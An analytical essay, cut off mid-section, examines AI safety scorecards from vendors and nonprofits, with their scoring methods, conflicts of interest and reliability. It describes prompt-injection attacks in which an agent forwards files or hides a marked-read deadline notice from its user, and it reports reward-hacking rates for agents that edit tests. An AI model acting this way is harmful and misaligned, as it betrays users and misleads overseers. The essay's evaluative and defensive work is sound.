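# AI safety scorecards published by companies that sell AI products, and whether outside measurements of model safety can be trusted

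## Who publishes AI safety scorecards and what they measure

On 1 December 2026, two companies each launched a public ranking of how safe AI models are. Gray Swan, which sells security testing and protective software for AI, published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with reports on 78 models. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models for people choosing between them, presented its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

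Both are safety scorecards, which are published tables that score or rank AI models or their makers on safety. Several have appeared since late 2024, and they meet a need. Caleb Sima, who chairs the AI safety initiative of the Cloud Security Alliance, wrote in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (2025) that corporate security chiefs kept asking whether they could trust a given model with their data and customers. A bank's security chief can't easily run thousands of attacks on forty models, and a scorecard that someone else has filled in saves that work.

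The publisher is often a vendor, meaning a company that runs a marketplace for models or sells AI models, AI security testing, or guardrails. A guardrail is software around a model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, such as a filter that stops a bank's chatbot from printing a customer's card number. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, called Gray Swan's tracker independent. Whether the word fits depends on what the publisher is supposed to be independent of, and on how much discretion it has in making the score, which is quite a lot.

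### How a score is made

The publisher first chooses which harms to test. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, limited an early leaderboard, *Adversarial Robustness*, to harms that nearly everyone recognises as harms, and Artificial Analysis did the same for its index. This makes grading easier, because few people will argue that a model should have helped with a chemical weapon. However, a buyer cannot use a high score to judge how a model handles bias or privacy, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

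Some test items are direct requests for harmful help. Others are jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help it should refuse. For example, a user who is refused weapon instructions rewords the request and gets them. Tests of AI agents (models that act for a user through tools such as email or a browser) may also include indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working. For example, an assistant sorting a mailbox opens a message that tells it to forward the owner's files to a stranger, and it forwards them.

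A model that refused everything would get the top score on a test made only of harmful requests. The better scorecards therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, such as when a model won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". Scale AI's current safety leaderboard, *Fortress*, pairs each of its more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart.

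Safety scores depend so heavily on the test items that they can change even when the models do not. CalypsoAI, a security company, publishes a monthly index of how well models resist attack. In August 2025, AI agents generated all 10,000 of its attack prompts for the first time, and the average score across the models it tested dropped by 12.5% (CalypsoAI, 2025). CalypsoAI attributed the drop to the new attacks. A buyer who compared the July and August scores would have seen an apparent decline in safety that was mostly, perhaps entirely, due to a harder test. CalypsoAI does ask readers to cite the version number with any score.

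The publisher then runs the models, and must decide what counts as part of the model. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, and tests open-weight models (those that anyone can download) on its own machines with no safety filters. This is a defensible way to show what a motivated attacker would encounter, but it doesn't compare the models on equal terms for a company choosing one to deploy behind its own guardrail.

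Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most publishers use a judge model, an AI model that decides whether another model's answer counts as a failure. For example, given a request for help with a cyberattack and the reply to it, the judge marks the reply safe or unsafe. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Scale AI's leaderboard, limits the judge's discretion. It uses a separate rubric for each prompt, with four to seven yes-or-no questions about what the answer contains.

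Two publishers can use the same test items and still run different tests. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original version applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses one judge model to grade the replies. The version in HELM Safety, a Stanford scorecard, sends each request to the model directly and uses a different judge. Both results are called HarmBench, but a model could do well on the direct version and badly on the original.

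The last step turns the grades into a number. The most common is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed under a stated definition of attack, attempt and success. The rate depends heavily on those definitions, so a headline could accurately report very different numbers from the same data. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models, and one set of figures on its site shows 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a success rate of 2.8%, where an attempt is a single message from a user. The same figures show that 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, got at least one break.

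Where a scorecard measures both refusal and over-refusal, the publisher must also decide how much weight to give each. A simple weighted average is S = w·r + (1 − w)·c, where r is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, c is the share of harmless requests that it answers, and w is the weight on refusal. If a cautious model has r = 98% and c = 70%, and a more permissive one has r = 90% and c = 95%, the permissive model scores higher with equal weights, 92.5 to 84. With w = 0.9, the cautious model scores higher, 95.2 to 90.5. The order flips at a weight of about 0.76, and experiments can't determine what the weight should be. Artificial Analysis uses a mean that favours refusal because it considers the harms it covers grave. Scale AI prints a risk score and an over-refusal score side by side but ranks only on risk, so over-refusal has no effect on the ranking.

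Some publishers include much more in their scores. RiskRubric grades models from A to F on six "pillars": resistance to attack, harmful-content filtering, transparency, reliability, privacy and reputation. In principle, a model that lost marks for weak resistance to attack could regain some of them by having clear licence terms.

### The publishers and what they sell

| Type of publisher | Examples | What the publisher sells |
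|---|---|---|
| Developers scoring their own models | OpenAI (Safety Evaluations Hub, May 2025) | The models on the scorecard |
| Marketplaces | Microsoft | Access to models from many developers |
| AI security companies and groups | Gray Swan, Cisco, Enkrypt, CalypsoAI (now part of F5), the RiskRubric group | Mostly attack testing and guardrails; RiskRubric planned fuller test data for enterprise users |
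| Data and benchmarking companies | Scale AI, Artificial Analysis | Training data and testing; benchmark data and analysis |
| Nonprofits and universities | FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Stanford (HELM Safety) | No models or guardrails |

OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer (the company that trained the model) evaluating its own models. It opened the Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* reported that critics were then accusing several developers of releasing models with late or missing safety reports. OpenAI had previously published its safety results mainly in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model at launch. The hub was meant to keep the results up to date after launch. Its four parts covered harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations (factual errors), and instruction hierarchy (whose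 instructions a model follows when they conflict).

OpenAI published some unflattering results, which is evidence against the view that companies publish only good ones. eWeek reported scores from 0.15 to 0.77 on conflicts between the instructions of a developer building on the model and those of a user. But the hub covered only OpenAI's models, so it couldn't help anyone compare them with a rival's, and OpenAI chose the tests. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that recent models scored close to perfectly on one of those tests, its standard set of disallowed requests, and that the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. By May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had a section on "challenging prompts" under the same heading. OpenAI now gathers its system cards on a page called *Deployment safety*.

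A Stanford group released *HELM Safety* in November 2024. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked up which results developers or the tests' creators had already reported for 24 prominent models on five existing safety tests. Of the 120 possible pairs of model and test, their table lists 17 as fully evaluated. Each developer had chosen a few tests, seldom the same ones as other developers, so readers could not compare the models. The Stanford group ran all five tests on all 24 models, covering six categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

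HELM Safety has since grown to 81 models, and each model's answers are public. However, Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks HELM's over-refusal test as saturated, which normally means that models score so near the top that the test can hardly tell them apart. The lab gives HarmBench the same mark. A scorecard can therefore become less useful for comparing models even when its publisher, in this case a university, has nothing to sell.

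AI security companies have a stronger commercial reason to keep their tests hard. They also have a reason to publish the results, because a scorecard advertises the tool that produced it. CalypsoAI shows the ten best models for free and directs readers who want to see the rest to its paid product for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures). F5, a larger security firm, bought CalypsoAI and continued the index, changing its name from the CalypsoAI Security Index to the Comprehensive AI Security Index, which has the same initials (F5, 2026). *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports in its abstract that safety scores differ between models, then points to the need for "scalable, customizable tools like Aymara AI", a product that the paper's author helped develop. These publishers had a use for the scores before they had the results,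 though this doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

The nonprofits take a different approach. FAR.AI, a research group, ranks models by how much it costs to find an attack that works reliably, a method it described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Concordia AI's platform tracks models from 15 developers because, as it explained in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, developers' self-assessments lack common standards and outside verification, and one-off tests by others don't track change over time.

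### Grading the company instead of the model

With the possible exception of one RiskRubric pillar, all the scorecards above rate how a model responds to requests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, instead grades what companies do. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators include whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws, how it protects whistleblowers, and whether it has a plan for controlling systems much more capable than today's.

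The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company received higher than a D+ in existential safety.

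The index includes some model scores, since HELM Safety is one of the inputs to its current harms domain. But a company can do better on model benchmarks than in the index overall. The institute credited Alibaba Cloud with stronger benchmark results than expected and gave it a C− for current harms, but its overall grade was a D−, with an F in both risk assessment and existential safety. Someone choosing a model for a customer-service chatbot might reasonably care more about the benchmark results, while a legislator might care more about how the company assesses risk.

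The index also shows that a publisher with no product to sell can still have an interest in the results. Companies get credit under one of the 37 indicators for engaging with the institute's own survey, and under another for endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. These indicators are a small part of the index and the institute lists them openly, but a company still loses marks for disagreeing with the institute about superintelligence.

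### Scorecard, evaluation, audit

Evaluations, scorecards and audits are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. An evaluation is a test in which somebody gives a model a set of items and records what happens. It can stay private or partly private. For example, Kaiyom and colleagues complained that the UK AI Safety Institute had reported results for five models without disclosing which five. A scorecard publishes evaluations of several models or companies side by side. An audit is a check against stated criteria, by someone with access to the evidence, that ends in a signed conclusion. The signature matters because it makes a named person or firm answerable if the conclusion turns out to be false.

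By that definition, none of the scorecards described here is an audit. RiskRubric comes closest in its wording, offering its report cards as "audit-ready evidence". An auditor could include such a card among other evidence, but it is a rating, not a certification. The Future of Life Institute has criteria and named reviewers, but the reviewers rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

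Auditors also sort checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the developer tests its own model, as OpenAI did for its hub. In a second-party check, the tester has a contract with the developer, either as a hired specialist or as a customer examining a supplier. In a third-party check, the tester has no such tie. AI companies use "third-party" more loosely. In a submission that appears in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI described METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous autonomy and deception respectively, as independent third-party labs, although they were testing in collaboration with OpenAI. In common usage, a third-party evaluator is any organisation that tests a model it did not build, even a competitor. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and OpenAI accepted that Anthropic had found several areas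 with room for improvement.

Under the stricter scheme, Gray Swan is a third party when it scores a model for its public tracker on its own initiative, and a second party when a developer hires it to test an unreleased model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Gray Swan among the outside testers for one release. For another release, it records that evaluators could publish their findings only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them. On its sales page for pre-release testing, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan promises developers findings rigorous enough to cite in their own model reports.

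So a security company can be independent of AI developers and still have a commercial interest in how safe their models appear. When it raised $40 million in May 2026, Gray Swan (2026) announced that it had over 20 customers among leading AI developers and large enterprises, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users, and counted 11 recent system cards that cite its work. It also sells enterprises software that protects AI systems while they run. These two groups of customers give it opposite incentives, since a developer would like a low break rate to print in its system card, while an enterprise is likelier to buy protection if it believes that models are unsafe without it. The business model alone doesn't show whether the company's scores would be biased, or in which direction.

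The publishers are also less separate from one another than they appear in the table. Artificial Analysis launched its index with a list of AI risks it had developed with Microsoft and Nvidia, and it thanked about two dozen other partners for their support, including Cisco, Scale AI and Gray Swan. It wrote that industry partners had identified the harms of most concern, and the index scores models on those harms. Several of those partners sell models or protection for models, and they had a say in which harms the index measures.

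## The case for scorecards published by AI security companies

Most public data on model safety come from the developers, as Whitehead noted when Gray Swan launched its tracker. Developers seldom run the same tests, so someone else has to test every model the same way. The case for AI security companies is that they already have people who attack models for a living, software that does it at scale, and income from other work to pay for tests no developer ordered.

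The attackers matter most, because attacks go out of date. A developer can train a model to resist any fixed set of attacks, and the model will then score well, but someone with a new idea still gets through. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, cite defences with reported attack success rates of 0% that attackers easily got past once they adapted. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests have to keep changing, because real attackers keep looking for new methods and fit them to the target.

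A university group that publishes a test and moves on to its next project can't easily keep up with new attacks, as the saturated tests in HELM Safety suggest. A security company has to collect new attacks anyway, because it sells protection against them. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions since September 2024, covering 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, and has paid participants more than $1 million in prizes.

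Public results also help buyers choose. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, gave the example of a company that downloads an open-weight model and hosts it on its own machines. The company can't rely on the model's developer to add filters or quick fixes, so it needs to know how the model behaves by default. Kolter also hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers make their models safer because they don't want to come last in public.

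MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks for AI systems, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety* that measuring models against common safety goals would help developers improve them. In 2023 it launched a benchmark for the time it takes to train a large language model, and results improved nearly threefold within five months. It expects similar progress on safety. But it concedes that safety, unlike speed, is contested, and that models can do well on test data they have trained on and badly on anything else. Unlike a faster training time, a lower attack success rate may therefore show only that a model has learned the test.

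### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, each of which gives all the results for one model. Gray Swan built 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also releases open-weight models. Besides chemical and biological misuse, manipulation and loss of control, the tracker covers security, data protection, harmful content, bias and the way models treat their users. One benchmark tests for "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The tracker covers a wider range than Artificial Analysis's index, but it requires more judgement calls about what counts as a failure.

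Coverage is uneven. The chemical and biological benchmarks each include 54 models, while the one for reward hacking includes 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon has eight, so a buyer can compare the two on at most eight benchmarks.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of developers' training data. It takes attacks from its competitions, whose participants don't know which model they are attacking. It releases its charts and the data behind them under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone reuse them with credit, and it gives readers a way to report errors.

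It also keeps a public changelog, which should help readers spot a change of test like the one behind CalypsoAI's August 2025 drop. The entry for 2 December 2026, the day after the launch, lists new results from version 2.0 of the prompt-injection benchmark for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That version is labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the publisher's name now appears among the models it scores.

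| Benchmark | What the percentage means | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Chance that an attacker hijacks the agent within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
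| Chemical misuse safeguards | Chance of a break within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |

The chemical results and the reward-hacking results for the two GPT-6.2 models, Neon and Hydrogen come from Gray Swan's site. The other results come from launch reports by Whitehead and by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*AI 作弊率测试出炉*).

Reward hacking is getting a good score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. Gray Swan averages the rate of reward hacking over 25 scenarios, so a score of about 4% could come from a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others, or from one that cheats occasionally in all of them. A buyer whose work resembles that one scenario would want to know which kind of model it is.

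For prompt injection, an attempt is one hostile text in material the agent reads during a task. The attacker gets 15 different texts for the headline figure, and the number allowed makes a large difference. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in the summer, Gray Swan's benchmark had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gave the model's results as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. So Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% within 15 attacks and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on chemical misuse within one attempt are not on the same scale, though both come from the same tracker. The one-attempt figures may also make models look safer than they are, since Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

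The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is far too large to be chance, though the gap between 2.3% and 2.5% might be. That difference would presumably matter to a company deciding whether to let Nemotron read its email. A developer's name is also a poor guide to how safe a model is, since the reward-hacking rates for Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The publisher also deserves credit for reporting bad results for its partners. Nvidia helped build most of the benchmarks, and its model did worst on prompt injection.

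The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also measures cheating with a benchmark called CheatBench, and its results agree only partly with Gray Swan's. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Claude does well and Grok does badly on both benchmarks. But IT Brew ranked Muse Spark second, so any OpenAI model on CheatBench must have cheated in at least 39% of cases, while OpenAI's models took the top four places on Gray Swan's benchmark. The tasks differ, and CheatBench may have covered older OpenAI models. Still, a buyer who read only one benchmark would get a very different view of OpenAI from a buyer who read only the other. The two groups are not entirely separate, because Andy Zou, who co-wrote Gray Swan's competition paper, also works with the center.

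### The prompt-injection competition

That paper, published in March 2026, is the best evidence that a security company can produce data nobody else has. It reports on a three-week public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and AI developers sponsored the contest. The institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped Gray Swan design the scenarios. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and receives the contest data, which it plans to use to improve its own security tests. Staff of the UK institute and CAISI co-wrote the paper with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the 13.

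In the 41 scenarios, agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each began with an ordinary task, such as a user asking an assistant to check for urgent email. In that example, one message in the mailbox came from the attacker, and the participant wrote the hostile part of it. In most scenarios the attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful, such as marking a notice about a contract deadline as read, and then gave the user a reply that hid it. This second condition makes the test more realistic, because people tend to read an agent's final answer and skip the long log of what it did.

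The grading relied less on judgement than usual. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A judge model then scored whether the reply hid the attack. The researchers kept the pass mark of 7 out of 10 from earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. They also gave each participant a different set of false names for the models, so that nobody could deliberately target a particular company's product.

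Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successful attacks in about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The prize fund was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack. Successes kept rising in step with attempts until the contest closed, so a longer contest would probably have turned up many more.

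After the contest, the researchers tried the winning attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. This suggests that the models differ in how hard they are to hijack, at least by this kind of attack. If each model had its own unrelated weaknesses, the rankings would depend mostly on which attacks the participants happened to think of. The results also suggest that a developer who tests only its own model could miss attacks that were found on a rival's model but also work on its own.

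Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, in which the attacker gets only one message, because participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker seldom would. They do not offer the rates as estimates of how often attacks happen in the world. Most models ran with extended reasoning off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst, was one of three that ran with it on. A small number of skilled participants also had an outsized influence on the results.

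The two governments' involvement is a good sign for the method, but it isn't an endorsement of the tracker, which came out nine months later and consists mostly of other tests. Gray Swan gave both institutes the full data, so people outside the company can recompute the contest's figures. It also published 95 of the attacks, all against an open-weight model, and the software for running the scenarios.

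### Cisco's leaderboard

Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced the LLM Security Leaderboard for Cisco, explained that half of a model's score comes from attacks made in a single message and half from conversations in which the attacker keeps trying. The Gray Swan contest did not cover the second kind. Cisco also tests models without added guardrails, to measure how much protection the model itself provides. Some cloud services apply filters that Cisco can't turn off, so a few scores may partly reflect those filters.

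The models on Gray Swan's public contest site run with guardrails on, its chief executive told Fortune (Nusca, 2026, *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents*). A company that plans to use a developer's hosted service would learn more from Gray Swan's setup, while one that plans to host a model itself would learn more from Cisco's.

Testing whole conversations matters because the results can be very different from those for single messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a separate study in which Cisco tested 15 models with 30,090 single messages and 1,456 longer conversations. The table shows five of the models. As an illustration, the last column applies the leaderboard's formula to the study's figures, averaging the share of single-message attacks that failed and the share of longer attacks that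 failed. It also gives Cisco's label for scores in that range.

| Model | Single-message attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 90.1 (excellent) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 86.3 (excellent) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 54.3 (fair) |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 52.1 (fair) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% | 38.8 (poor) |

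GPT-5.4 resists single-message attacks better than Claude Opus 4.6 but scores worse once multi-turn attacks are included. Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Micro get almost the same combined score for opposite reasons, so a buyer should look at the single-message and multi-turn scores separately. A model can be rated "excellent" even if a quarter of the persistent attacks on it succeed. Settings also matter, since turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%.

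These findings are useful, and a developer would have had little reason to publish them about its own model. Cisco concluded that no model is safe against a patient attacker without guardrails, monitoring and red-teaming around it. This may well be right, but those protections are also what AI security companies sell. Cisco offers the leaderboard "as-is", guarantees nothing about any model on it, and tells users to make their own assessment, whereas an auditor would vouch for the scores.

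### Do developers compete on the scores?

A race to the top depends on developers caring about their rank in the table, and there is decent evidence that some do. Anthropic included the results of Gray Swan's prompt-injection test in the system card for Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind had the worst model in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, but by December it had the two best on the tracker's version of the test.

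Developers also help pay for the attacks. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the earlier fund, and Nusca listed Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said participants in the company's first contest, in September 2024, found it relatively easy to jailbreak models from every developer. He said developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

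It is harder to show that the rankings caused the improvement. Developers had a strong reason to work on prompt injection anyway, because they want to sell agents that read email and browse the web, and customers won't buy agents that strangers can hijack. Gray Swan's contests also give developers the successful attacks on their own models. A developer that trains on those attacks will probably do better on the next test, which draws on similar ones. The gain in safety is much larger if the training also helps against attacks nobody has submitted yet.

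Comparisons over time have the same problem as CalypsoAI's monthly averages. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. Opus 5's rate of 0.2% is more than twenty times lower, but the earlier benchmark may have used stronger attacks. The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is better evidence of improvement, because both figures come from one published comparison. This evidence makes it likely that developers want to score well, but the claim that public scores make models safer is plausible and still unproven.

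### What the case needs to be true

Expertise and effort are good reasons to pay attention to these scorecards. But a buyer can rely on them only if the publisher's interests don't bias the scores, other people can check the scores, and a better score means a safer model in actual use.

Being good at breaking models does not make a company's scorecard trustworthy. Gray Swan says that it funds its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but several of the developers it ranks are also its customers. Keeping the test items private stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from rerunning the tests. A model that resists 15 attacks in a simulated mailbox may still fail against an attacker who has a month to work on it. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* quotes Nick Winter of Gray Swan as saying that the field needs credible evidence that people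 can verify and challenge, and it is fair to hold his company's tracker to that standard.

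## The case that sellers should not grade models

A company that sells AI products can bias a safety scorecard without faking any results. It decides which harms to test, how many attempts the attacker gets, whether to leave filters on and how to turn the grades into a ranking, and it can defend almost any choice it makes. If it stands to gain from a particular outcome, it will probably find the choices that lead to that outcome a little more reasonable than the others, perhaps without noticing. Readers seldom see the options it rejected, so they can't easily tell whether this has happened.

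A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one result over another. Vendors have several, and each is likely to distort their scorecards in a different way.

| What the publisher does | When it gains | What to expect if this affects the scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Sells guardrails | Bare models look unsafe | Hard attacks, filters off, alarming labels |
| Runs a marketplace for models | The models it sells look safe | Easy tests, generous labels |
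| Tests models for developers | Developers keep hiring it | Lenient scores for customers, or customers who arrive better prepared |
| Builds benchmarks | Developers quote its benchmark | Tests that developers are happy to print |
| Chooses harms with partners | The partners stay | Gaps where a partner's products would do badly |

Anyone who calls a scorecard "biased" should therefore specify whom the bias favours and what it distorts. Bias can change the level of the scores or their order. Suppose a guardrail company picks attacks that succeed five times as often as a milder set would, so that two models' failure rates rise from 2% and 4% to 10% and 20%. Both models now look more dangerous, but the better one still comes first. A buyer choosing between the two can still pick the safer one, but a buyer deciding whether to pay for a guardrail may buy one it doesn't need. A tester that favours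 a customer can get the overall level about right but the order wrong.

One company can have most of these interests at once, as Gray Swan does. Some of the pressures may cancel out, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

### Microsoft's leaderboard and a rival's criticism

Microsoft sells access to many developers' models through its Foundry platform, and since June 2025 it has ranked models there by safety. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) presents the ranking as a way for customers to weigh safety alongside quality, cost and speed. The ranking uses HarmBench, whose harmful requests fall into seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violation. A chart plots safety against quality so customers can find the most capable model above a chosen level of safety. Separate rankings measure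 how well models detect toxic text and how much they know about subjects useful for making weapons.

If Microsoft's interest as a seller affected the ranking, the most likely sign would be an easy test. A month later, its rival Enkrypt AI made roughly that charge in *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025). Enkrypt pointed out that Microsoft sent HarmBench's requests to the models directly, without jailbreaks or longer conversations in which an attacker builds up to the request. It also objected that the attack success rate counts a mild breach of policy the same as detailed help with something dangerous.

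Some of its other complaints are about what the numbers mean. Microsoft measures whether a model can recognise toxic text, but as Enkrypt AI noted, a model that recognises it well could still write it. Microsoft switched safety filters off for HarmBench and the toxicity test but left them on for the test of weapons-related knowledge, so a low score on the weapons test may partly reflect the filter. Microsoft also gave no margins of error. On a test with 200 requests, a model that fails 5% of the time has a margin of about three percentage points either way, so a model with a 4% failure rate could easily rank ahead of one with 6% by luck.

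Most of this criticism is right, and Liu's description confirms the point about toxic text. But Enkrypt AI went too far in listing weapons, regulated substances and criminal planning among the missing topics, because the seven categories in Liu's announcement include chemical and biological weapons, drugs and illegal activities. The gap it found on self-harm is more serious, because Liu recommended the ranking as especially valuable in fields such as healthcare and education, where an AI system may well talk to people in distress.

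Enkrypt AI has its own interests, since it sells red-teaming and guardrails. It offered its own leaderboard as an answer to many of the faults it had found, then told companies that models in use need real-time guardrails and invited them to book a demonstration. Its risk scores now appear next to the models in Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, where they advertise the company to people choosing a model. Models would look less safe if Microsoft acted on most of its complaints, as one would expect from a company that sells protection. The complaints are still mostly correct. A competitor has good reasons to look for faults that the publisher has no reason to look for, and readers can check the faults it reports without trusting its motives.

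Microsoft had in effect already answered part of the criticism. Liu acknowledged that no single public benchmark covers all of model safety, that many benchmarks are saturated, and that a score can overestimate or underestimate how a model performs in real use. Liu claimed only that HarmBench gives "a high-level understanding of safety trends". The method also works against a seller's interest in two ways, because other researchers, not Microsoft, wrote the HarmBench questions, and because models look worse with the filters off than they would with them on. However, a customer who sorts a list of models by safety may never read the caveats.

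Microsoft probably has less to gain from how the models on its platform rank against each other than from how safe they look overall. It earns money whichever of them a customer picks, though it may earn more on some than on others. So its ranking is better evidence about which of two models refuses more harmful requests than about whether either is safe enough for a hospital.

### When the developer is also a customer

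A company that tests models for developers has the opposite problem, because its customers care a great deal about how models rank. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. It runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without guardrails, and the vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. It also scores all three companies on its public tracker.

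A developer unhappy with its score could take its business to another tester, though Gray Swan would be hard to replace entirely. For one release, the Future of Life Institute lists at least eight outside testers besides Gray Swan. One of them, FAR.AI, tested for jailbreaks involving biology, which overlaps with Gray Swan's work on that release.

Gray Swan might soften a customer's score, but its products could also skew the results without any dishonesty. On its sales page for developers, Gray Swan offers an automated attacker trained on strategies from its public contests, a steady supply of successful attacks that a developer can use to train its model, and results for competing models. The public tracker uses attacks from the same contests, so a paying developer can practise on material similar to the test. Its model could then score better than models from developers who don't pay, even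 if Gray Swan grades every model fairly.

Unless the practice also helps against new kinds of attack, the score overstates the model's safety relative to a model whose developer bought nothing. Keeping the tracker's test items private prevents the simplest form of the problem. Gray Swan could reduce it further by reserving some contest attacks for the tracker and keeping them out of paid work.

Whitehead reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both customers, had the seven best scores on a reward hacking benchmark. Preparation or favouritism may have helped them, but it's also quite possible that developers who care more about safety both build safer models and hire more testers. Google DeepMind is a customer too, and one of its models did very badly on the same benchmark, which makes favouritism less likely.

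Developers also have reasons to want a strict tester. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside testing. A tester that misses a serious flaw before release doesn't provide that protection, and the flaw may embarrass the developer later. But OpenAI also wrote that it hoped to foster trust in its safeguards. A report full of failures would help the company find blind spots, but publishing it would do much less to build trust. Testers therefore likely have a stronger incentive to please the developer when their findings will be published than when they will stay private.

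### Developers quoting the test

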